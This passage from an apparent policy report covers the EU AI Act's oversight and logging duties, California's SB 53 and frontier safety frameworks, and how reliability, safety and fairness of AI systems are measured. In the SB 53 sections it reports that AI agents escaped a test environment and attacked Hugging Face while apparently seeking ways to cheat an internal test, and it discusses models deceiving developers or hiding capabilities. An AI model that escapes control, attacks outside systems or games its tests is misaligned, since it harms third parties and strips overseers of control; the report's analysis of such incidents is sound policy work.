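Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, setting and autonomy. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,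 training and authority.

An assessor can easily check whether the hiring software has an override button, but it is much harder to judge whether the oversight is effective. A recruiter who gets a ranked list of 400 applicants may have the power to change any ranking, but spend five seconds on each and accept nearly all of them. That could mean the rankings are good, or that the recruiter has stopped thinking about them. The company could find out by planting obvious mistakes, such as a well-qualified applicant near the bottom, and counting how many the recruiter catches. Article 14 neither requires such a test nor sets a pass mark.

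The article is far more precise about one use, identifying people remotely, for example by matching faces on a camera to a database. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The legislators thus turned human oversight into a rule for a specific use whose dangers they understood.

Article 12, on logging, follows the same pattern. High-risk systems must automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works, but the Act does not list those events for most systems. It does for remote identification systems, whose logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. Companies must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. A hiring company would therefore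 know the minimum time to keep its log, but not exactly what to record in it.

Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so companies have good reason to want to know what they must do to comply. Harmonised standards are supposed to specify this. A developer that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. The developer can choose another method, but then has to show that the method works.

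### Late standards and postponed duties

In 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce standards on ten subjects, including human oversight and record-keeping, by the end of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline, and in October 2025 they changed their procedures to try to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. A finished standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

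In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the dates by which companies had to comply, citing the late standards, and legislators reached a political deal in May 2026. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) called the deal the first real political acknowledgement that the original Act had created major problems for companies trying to implement it. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, which would have begun in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

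Most of the delay arose because standards bodies work by consensus among experts from many countries, and here they had to cover ten difficult subjects at once in about two years. Critics of principles could take the delay as proof that nobody can make "human oversight" specific. But flight recorder rules also took decades to become as detailed as they are now, and "record what the aircraft does" was still a meaningful aim.

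The contents of the standards will be better evidence than their dates. According to VDE, the draft on logging would have developers use risk management to choose what to record, which suggests that a finished standard can still leave the central question to the company. A standard on human oversight could do the same by requiring developers to choose "appropriate" measures and document their reasons. Regulators could then easily check the documents, but two assessors might disagree about the measures as much as before. If the standard instead described how to test whether overseers notice errors, the principle would become considerably more specific.

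Some parts of Article 14 will probably always need judgement. A pass mark for catching planted errors might suit hiring software, where a recruiter has time to look again, but not a system that warns of an imminent collision. A single, precise test for every AI system therefore seems unachievable, but a standards body can write separate standards for different uses, although this is slow.

The legislators did not have to wait for a standard, because Article 14 does not legally depend on one. Authorities could have enforced it as the FSA enforced fair treatment, by publishing guidance and deciding cases. Postponement spared companies the uncertainty of being judged under an untested principle, but it also delayed the decisions that would have reduced that uncertainty.

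### What enforceable principles have in common

British finance had a regulator with clear powers, published guidance, a growing body of decisions, and sanctions that firms took seriously. The other cases each lacked one or more of these.

Montana had officers and penalties to enforce its "reasonable and proper" speed law, but no guidance on what the law required. The Garante could impose sanctions and draw on European guidance, but it acted after the case should have moved to another authority. The AI Act provides for large fines, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and no authority has decided what effective oversight requires.

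These conditions need not all come from a single regulator. Courts have worked out what "reasonable care" requires over many years of deciding injury claims. But this works best when victims know who harmed them and can afford to sue. A rejected job applicant may not know that software ranked the applications, so an authority that can demand records is likely to matter more for AI than it does for road accidents.

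The conditions also take time to develop. The FSA's predecessor first issued principles in 1992, almost two decades before the banks' case reached the High Court. Authorities cannot punish breaches of Article 14 in hiring software before December 2027, and investigations and appeals will take longer. Companies will therefore have to make many early decisions about human oversight without precedents.

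## What happens when the law holds companies to their own safety promises?

Legislators can require each company to write, publish and follow its own safety plan, and penalise any company that breaks it. They then do not have to define safety themselves. A court would compare the company's conduct with its plan, which should be easier than deciding what "effective" human oversight requires. California has regulated the developers of the most powerful AI models this way since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

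### How California's SB 53 works

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts most of its duties on large developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced kind. A developer counts as large if it had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, and a model counts as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must:

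- publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and comply with it
- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification
- publish a report on each new model, with a summary of its risk assessments
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks or its compliance with the framework
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

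"Catastrophic" means a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

The law requires the framework to cover ten topics, including cybersecurity, outside assessments and the company's internal use of its models, but the company decides the content. For example, a developer must describe the thresholds it uses to decide that a model is dangerous, but it can set them at any level.

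Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have these duties, compared with a ceiling of 4% under the GDPR. The text doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a breach that lasted for months might bring several penalties.

A company can defend a misleading statement by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The duty to follow the framework has no such exception, so a company that honestly misread its own framework could still be in breach.

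Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces successive drafts, shows that legislators also removed a requirement for yearly independent audits starting in 2030. They replaced a requirement that companies describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" with one that each describe how it "approaches" the ten topics.

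New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California has no such requirement, so its attorney general has to rely on company reports, whistleblowers, outside watchdogs and subpoenas to discover a breach.

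### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public argument about whether a company had broken SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates how dangerous a model's abilities are and links high ratings to safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, treated the model as the company's first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests, including one that required a multi-step attack on a simulated network. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had High capability but could not rule it out.

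The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating required further safeguards against the model deceiving its developers, sabotaging their research or hiding what it can do, and accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied (*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026).

Its defence had two parts. OpenAI said that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. Assuming the safeguards were missing, OpenAI needed to be right on both points:

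| What the framework requires | If the model has long-range autonomy | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for every model rated High in cybersecurity | Breach | Breach |
| Safeguards only when the model also has long-range autonomy | Breach | No breach |

OpenAI more or less conceded the assumption. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report that such a risk calls for.

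The first part of the defence concerns the meaning of a document that OpenAI wrote. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and two other commentators agreed. Gallagher reports their views in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project itself. But no outside body was responsible for settling the question before the release. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. It would be sensible to treat safety frameworks the same way, but SB 53 doesn't require courts to do so.

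The second part is a question of fact that nobody had a good way to answer. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of computer tasks, and on its own experts' judgement. The system card also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tested the model, saw it continue to make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This is some evidence of long-range autonomy but doesn't prove it, because the center's experts may have guided the model and OpenAI had not specified how many hours would count.

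OpenAI also handled its two uncertainties differently. It gave the model the High cyber rating because it could not rule that rating out, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it. The company can reply that the model had passed the hacking tests, while the proxy tests for autonomy were negative. Still, a negative result does little to justify leaving out a safeguard when the people running the test consider it inadequate.

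A more precise promise would have avoided most of this. OpenAI could have written that the safeguards apply to any model rated High in cybersecurity that completes at least half of a fixed list of eight-hour tasks without help. An outsider could then have rerun the tasks and counted how many the model completed.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not appear to have brought a case over GPT-5.3-Codex since then, so no court has decided whether OpenAI's reading was right.

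### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, later filed against OpenAI, describes an attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The agents were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal test.

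This looks like just the kind of event that a law on catastrophic AI risk should bring to a government's attention. But state officials said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The definitions help to explain why. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
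- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The first three require actual harm, and a loss of control that damages only computer systems doesn't meet the third. The fourth requires no injury, but someone has to show both deception and a greater risk of catastrophe. Legislators deliberately narrowed the definitions with an amendment that limited certain categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

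That amendment excluded most near misses, which organisations should report under Shneiderman's guidelines. An escape that injures nobody is a clear example of a near miss. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said after the attack that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

OpenAI asked for a stronger law in August, a year after lobbying against SB 53. It wanted California to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, as warning that the extra costs could form a "moat" protecting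 OpenAI from smaller rivals. His warning has limited force while the main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would matter more if legislators lowered that figure. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary.

The fullest assessment so far is more favourable to the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that governments face a dilemma because acting early risks entrenching bad policies and acting late leaves people exposed. It treats SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence. Companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and the government checks their claims. The report calls the law a "critical first step" but wants California to improve its ability to evaluate models and to ensure that it gets enough information about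 serious incidents. Some contributors have since moved to OpenAI, Anthropic and the California office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well but are no longer all disinterested.

There is a good case for defending the law as a way to gather evidence, but that makes its narrow reporting threshold a more serious problem. A law meant to inform the government should have led to a report on the Hugging Face attack.

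### Deception law

California did act on the attack, using older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September, and his office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, and the front page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. He could use those laws because SB 53 adds to companies' other legal duties without replacing them.

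Much of the case still concerns OpenAI's public statements about safety. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that it missed or ignored signs of escape and broke its own internal policies. He also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered his subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages. A company spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The court has not yet ruled on any of these claims.

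The Unfair Competition Law is one of many laws against misleading the public. Companies don't have to make safety promises, but a regulator can treat a false one as deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has long used its power over "unfair or deceptive" practices this way, including against firms that broke their own privacy policies. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball described an FTC inquiry into OpenAI and other developers that seemed likely to escalate. In mid-October 2026, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The subpoenas show that the agency is interested in the companies' safeguards, but they don't show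 that it has found a false statement.

Florida had sued OpenAI in June, claiming that the company had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings (Fortune, 2026). In its complaint, the state quotes OpenAI's public assurances and argues that they were false (PPC Land). Some of these assurances are much easier to test than others. OpenAI told parents in advertisements that ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections", and an investigator could open a teenager's account and look for times when the protections were off. There is no comparable test for its statement that safety is "core to our mission", and courts tend to treat such general claims as harmless boasting. Clearer promises therefore carry more legal risk, as they do under SB 53.

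### The reward for promising less

Suppose one company promises 20 safety checks before each release and completes 19, while its rival promises five and completes all five. The first company did nearly four times as much checking, but only it has broken its framework. A lawyer advising either company would suggest shorter promises with more room for judgement.

xAI's experience shows why. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, the company said that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit wasn't meant for coding models, but the conflict was obvious to anyone who could compare two numbers. Google had left itself more room by promising new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". When it released a version of its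 Gemini model in February 2026 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from 31.1% for the earlier model, it first said that the existing safety evaluations still applied. It later said it had carried out more.

Anthropic's case is the closest thing to direct evidence that the law itself changes what companies promise. Anthropic already had a detailed voluntary plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but shortly before SB 53 took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding measures attached to them. This description comes from the Midas Project, which campaigns against such practices, so it is not neutral. Still, Anthropic would have had less reason to write a second document if it had expected no legal consequences from the first.

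In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. SB 53 is a less likely cause of this change, because the promise was in the voluntary plan. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original plan, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Competition can therefore weaken promises even where the law does not enforce them.

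Google's withdrawal of its pledge on weapons is another example. In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, the company published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list in February 2025. Two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead AI development in a competitive world. SB 53 would probably have made little difference. It covers catastrophic risks, not weapons work in general, and even if it had covered the pledge, it would have required little more than the explanation Google published.

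Defenders of SB 53 argue, among other things, that publicity discourages companies from weakening their promises. Watchdogs can compare each version of a framework with the last, as the Midas Project does, and the law protects employees responsible for safety who report violations. This scrutiny works against a company that wants to weaken its framework quietly, but less well against one willing to do so openly and accept a few days of criticism.

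The duty to justify changes has the same limit. A company could revise its framework, release a model the next day and publish the new text with its reasons four weeks later. No official has to approve those reasons. However, a change cannot erase an earlier breach, so OpenAI could not escape liability for GPT-5.3-Codex by clarifying its framework afterwards.

The ten compulsory topics also set a minimum, since no company can leave out cybersecurity or the risks of using a model internally. The protection this gives depends on how much detail the attorney general and the courts demand. The minimum is very low if a company can comply by stating that it "considers appropriate measures" on each topic.

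The ban on misleading statements is a more promising way to deal with Anthropic's two documents. It covers any materially misleading statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it appears. Anthropic could face a penalty for saying that it was following its voluntary plan when it was not, even though the law does not make that plan binding. It would still be free to change the plan and say so.

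Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, argues that the law's lack of detail is a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Companies sometimes act on their own thresholds. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical level of cyber capability, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until stronger controls were in place. This is OpenAI's own account, given a month after the Hugging Face attack, when it had a strong incentive to appear careful. The episode still shows that a company can write a threshold that later delays its work and costs it money.

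Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write the technical details, but she does not want the companies to write them either. She would follow the example of financial reporting, where an expert body sets the accounting standards and a regulator oversees that body. A company could then no longer reduce its legal risk by weakening the standard it is held to.

### Legal defences for companies that follow a voluntary framework

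Some state laws already refer to standards that companies did not write themselves. These laws help a company in court if it followed the standard, but they don't penalise a company for ignoring the standard.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans certain harmful uses of AI, such as systems intended to encourage people to harm themselves. A company can avoid liability if it finds the violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework for managing risk. This gives companies a reason to look for problems as well as to have the right documents.

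Colorado's legislators wrote a similar defence into their 2024 law on high-risk AI, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. To use the defence, a company had to find and correct the violation and otherwise comply with the NIST framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. In 2025 the legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, so the law is more useful as an example of how to word such a defence than as evidence of how one works in practice.

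These defences reverse the incentive under SB 53, because a company that follows more of the framework's recommendations has more legal protection. But the guidance is still vague, because NIST leaves many measures and thresholds to the organisation. A Texas court would have to decide how much of it a company could skip and still comply "substantially".

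## Can reliability, safety and trustworthiness be measured?

A company can comply "substantially" with NIST's guidance and still sell a system that fails too often, so someone has to measure the system as well as review the company's documents. Repeated tests can measure reliability fairly well. Safety is much harder to measure when the worst harms are rare, and the usual measures of fairness conflict with each other. Surveys that ask users whether they trust a system don't measure its trustworthiness.

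### From a principle to a number

Turning "pain pumps should be reliable" into a test takes four steps. The first is to name the concept, which here is reliability. The second is to define it more narrowly, for example as delivering doses within 5% of the set amount. The third is to choose an indicator that an assessor can count, such as the share of 10,000 test doses that fall within that range. The fourth is to set a threshold for what share is good enough, perhaps 99.9%. The ISO/IEC and NIST definitions help with the second step, but others must choose the indicator and the threshold. Researchers who score companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House must follow the same steps.

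A poor choice at any step can make a precise number misleading. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows terms for this problem from the social sciences. A "construct" is something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or fairness, so researchers infer it from things they can observe. "Construct validity" is how well a measurement captures the construct it is meant to measure.

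Their clearest example comes from American healthcare. Some health systems used software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The programmes were for patients with the greatest needs, but the software predicted which patients would cost the most. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than equally ill white patients. The software could therefore have predicted costs perfectly and still chosen the wrong patients. When Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one of these models, only 18% of the patients it selected were Black.

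A measurement should also give a similar result when someone repeats it. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose effectiveness score, based on students' test results, was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

They divide construct validity into seven aspects. The table applies them to an imaginary benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that scores a chatbot's safety by how often it refuses dangerous requests.

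| Aspect | Question for the imaginary benchmark |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does refusing requests cover all of safety, including accidents such as deleting a user's files? |
| Convergent validity | Do chatbots with high scores also do well on other, well-established safety tests? |
| Discriminant validity | Could a chatbot get a high score just by refusing nearly everything? |
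| Predictive validity | Do chatbots with high scores cause fewer incidents in use? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do scores fall, as researchers would expect, when developers remove the safety training? |
| Consequential validity | What happens once companies rely on the score? Will they train chatbots to refuse harmless requests? |

Validity is a matter of degree, so a benchmark can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. Many benchmarks come with little evidence on any of them. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from conference papers published up to 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.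 Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others often can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

The reviewers also agreed only moderately with each other. When two of them assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These reviewers were specialists with a detailed list of questions, so assessors given only the word "trustworthy" will probably agree less.

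*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that construct validity still gets limited attention in AI evaluation, and cites evidence that tests of AI agents do not support the productivity claims people base on them.

### Reliability: one success or many?

Suppose an AI agent handles refund requests and succeeds 90% of the time. If each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For 20 attempts, it is about 12%. The same arithmetic applies to a single 20-step job if any mistake ruins it.

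Real failures are rarely independent. A second agent might also succeed 90% of the time, but handle every dollar refund correctly and fail on the 10% of requests that are in other currencies. If it attempted each request five times, it would succeed all five times on 90% of them. It is also easier to manage, because staff can send it only the dollar refunds. A single success rate can't distinguish the two agents, so an assessor has to run the same tasks several times.

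Google researchers did this on simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 136 questions and three close variants of each, making 544 in all. They asked each of 18 models every question six times. They then estimated how often a model would get all four versions of a question right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

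The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure, which required a model to be right every time, they averaged 86%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%. Gaps between models were also wider on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29 points behind on the stricter measure.

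The top five models would have averaged only about 60% if their errors had been independent. They did better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Once someone has found questions of the first kind, a developer can warn users about them, but the second kind is harder to anticipate.

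Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed. This makes the exam harder than a random sample of simple questions, so the 86% does not estimate how often these models fail in everyday use. People who answered the 136 original questions got 91% right, but each person tried each question only once, so there is no human score comparable to the 86%.

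The result also depends on the type of question and the definition of failure. Under the strict measure, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on text questions, but between 64% and 89% on questions with images. For a company that only wants to summarise letters, the text scores matter most. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which is reasonable because a model has no good reason to refuse a task such as counting mugs. If they had not counted refusals as failures, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored about 67% instead of 63%.

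Agents need broader tests, because they take actions and can fail in more ways. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, proposed twelve measures in four groups:

- consistency, such as whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task
- robustness, such as whether it copes when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription"
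- predictability, such as whether its stated confidence matches its success rate
- safety, which covers how often it breaks a constraint and how much harm results

Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, one for general assistants and one for customer service. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Newer models may do better.

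Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of an agent's results as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is its success rate on a task. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The measure is useful for separating consistency from ability, as they intended, but a buyer who saw only this score could choose an agent that never works. The buyer also needs the success rate, because the ISO/IEC definition requires a reliable system to do what is required of it.

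Tests can contain mistakes. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer service set, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. An agent that confidently gives a right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Both studies also used AI models for some of the grading, a practice that *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) questions using Jacobs and Wallach's framework. Kelly and colleagues checked their grader with a second model, which flagged about 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly defensible.

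### Safety: how much does a clean record prove?

Suppose a company tests a system 1,000 times and nobody gets hurt. If the true rate of harm were 3 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no harm would be about 5% (0.997^1,000), and a higher rate would make that result even less likely. Statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 1,000. They cannot rule out a lower rate, such as 2 in 1,000, because that rate would produce no harm in 1,000 tests about one time in seven.

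The general "rule of three" says that after *n* independent trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the company needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 474,000 trials in total, with no second failure.

A rate of 1 in 100,000 may still be too high for a popular product. At that rate, a chatbot that answers 10 million questions a day would cause harm 100 times a day. Rabanser and colleagues cite a far stricter US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or 1,000 aircraft flying day and night for more than 340 years.

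Engineers therefore can't rely on testing alone, so they also work out how the parts of a system could fail. If two flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Having a second AI model check the first adds less protection than multiplying their failure rates would imply, because different models often make the same mistakes. In one of Kelly and colleagues' sets of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, although they did well on the other three.

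The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is often untrue:

- Running 300 questions 1,000 times each is not the same as 300,000 independent trials, because it reveals nothing about a 301st question.
- Customers may use the system in ways the testers did not think of, or with different equipment, like the hospitals whose scanners differed from those that produced the training images.
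- An attacker who finds one request that gets past the safeguards can send it repeatedly, so an average over ordinary requests doesn't apply.
- Developers update AI systems often, and a clean record for the old version is only indirect evidence about the new one.
- Testers may miss a harm that takes months to appear.

Careful testing is still worthwhile. A single serious failure can show that a system is unsafe, and 1,000 clean trials rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. But those trials alone give a company no basis for claiming a rate of 1 in 100,000.

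Counting failures is also not enough because, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes, most failures by AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic. To account for this, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the chance that an agent breaks a constraint by the average severity of the harm (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high), then subtract the result from 1. An agent that causes low-severity harm in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, as does one that causes high-severity harm in 1% of tasks, though few hospitals would regard the two as equally safe.

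The weights reflect a value judgement, and people could reasonably choose others. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a high average. They recommend treating safety as a separate requirement.

### Fairness: a principle that does not choose its measure

The word "fair" doesn't specify which measure of fairness to use. In the earlier loan example, the bank's software was fair by one measure, because it made errors at the same rates in both groups, but unfair by another, because its flags were less accurate in one group.

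Now suppose the bank makes the flags equally accurate for both groups. In each, 80% of the people the software flags would default (its precision), and it flags 80% of those who would default (its sensitivity). As before, 50% of the first group and 20% of the second would default.

| Per 1,000 applicants | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
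| Flagged, and would default | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, but would repay | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| Sensitivity | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

A person who would repay the loan is four times as likely to be turned down in the first group as in the second. The bank can truthfully say that its flags mean the same thing for everyone, even though a rejected applicant from the first group can truthfully say that reliable borrowers like them are wrongly rejected more often.

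Better programming cannot remove the conflict, because the numbers are linked. If *b* is the share of a group that would default, then

false positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − precision) / precision × *b* / (1 − *b*)

When two groups have the same sensitivity and precision but different values of *b*, their false positive rates must differ. The only practical exception is software that makes no false flags. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar theorem for systems that give each person a risk score. Unless the groups default at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, a score cannot mean the same thing in both groups while future defaulters have the same average score in each group and future repayers do too.

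The bank could make the two groups' false positive rates equal by lowering the first group's to 5% while keeping its precision at 80%. But it would then catch only 20% of that group's defaulters, so it would no longer catch an equal share of defaulters in each group.

These theorems came out of a dispute about COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would be arrested again. Journalists showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. The company that made it replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Jacobs and Wallach argue that this statistical dispute was a disagreement about values. That seems right, since both sets of figures could be correct.

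The disagreement also hid a problem with the data. COMPAS defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but police arrest some innocent people and miss many crimes. If they arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the measured difference in reoffending between the groups is partly due to policing. This error can't be detected from any of the three percentages in the table.

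### Trustworthiness: why asking users is not enough

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust a system. Suppose 200 nurses give a pain pump an average of 6 out of 7. A faulty update then makes the pump give 10% too much morphine. Until the nurses notice, they will probably still give it a 6, even though it has become less trustworthy. The score might also fall if another company's pump killed a patient, even though this pump had not changed.

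These surveys can reveal that nurses distrust a pump, which matters because a hospital gains little from even an excellent pump if nurses refuse to use it. But the surveys measure an attitude, which can also depend on a friendly design or a famous brand.

ISO/IEC defines trustworthiness as meeting expectations "in a verifiable way", so to measure it an assessor would need a written list of what patients and staff expect, results for each item, and a way for outsiders to check those results. An independent audit can supply some of this evidence, but the fact that an audit took place is only a process measure.

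Researchers can also measure whether people's trust matches the system's performance. Suppose a nurse reviews 100 doses that the software suggests, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. A nurse who accepts all 100 trusts it too much, and one who rejects 50 trusts it too little. An ideal nurse would accept the 90 and reject the 10, but could get the same score on a trust survey as the nurse who accepts all 100.

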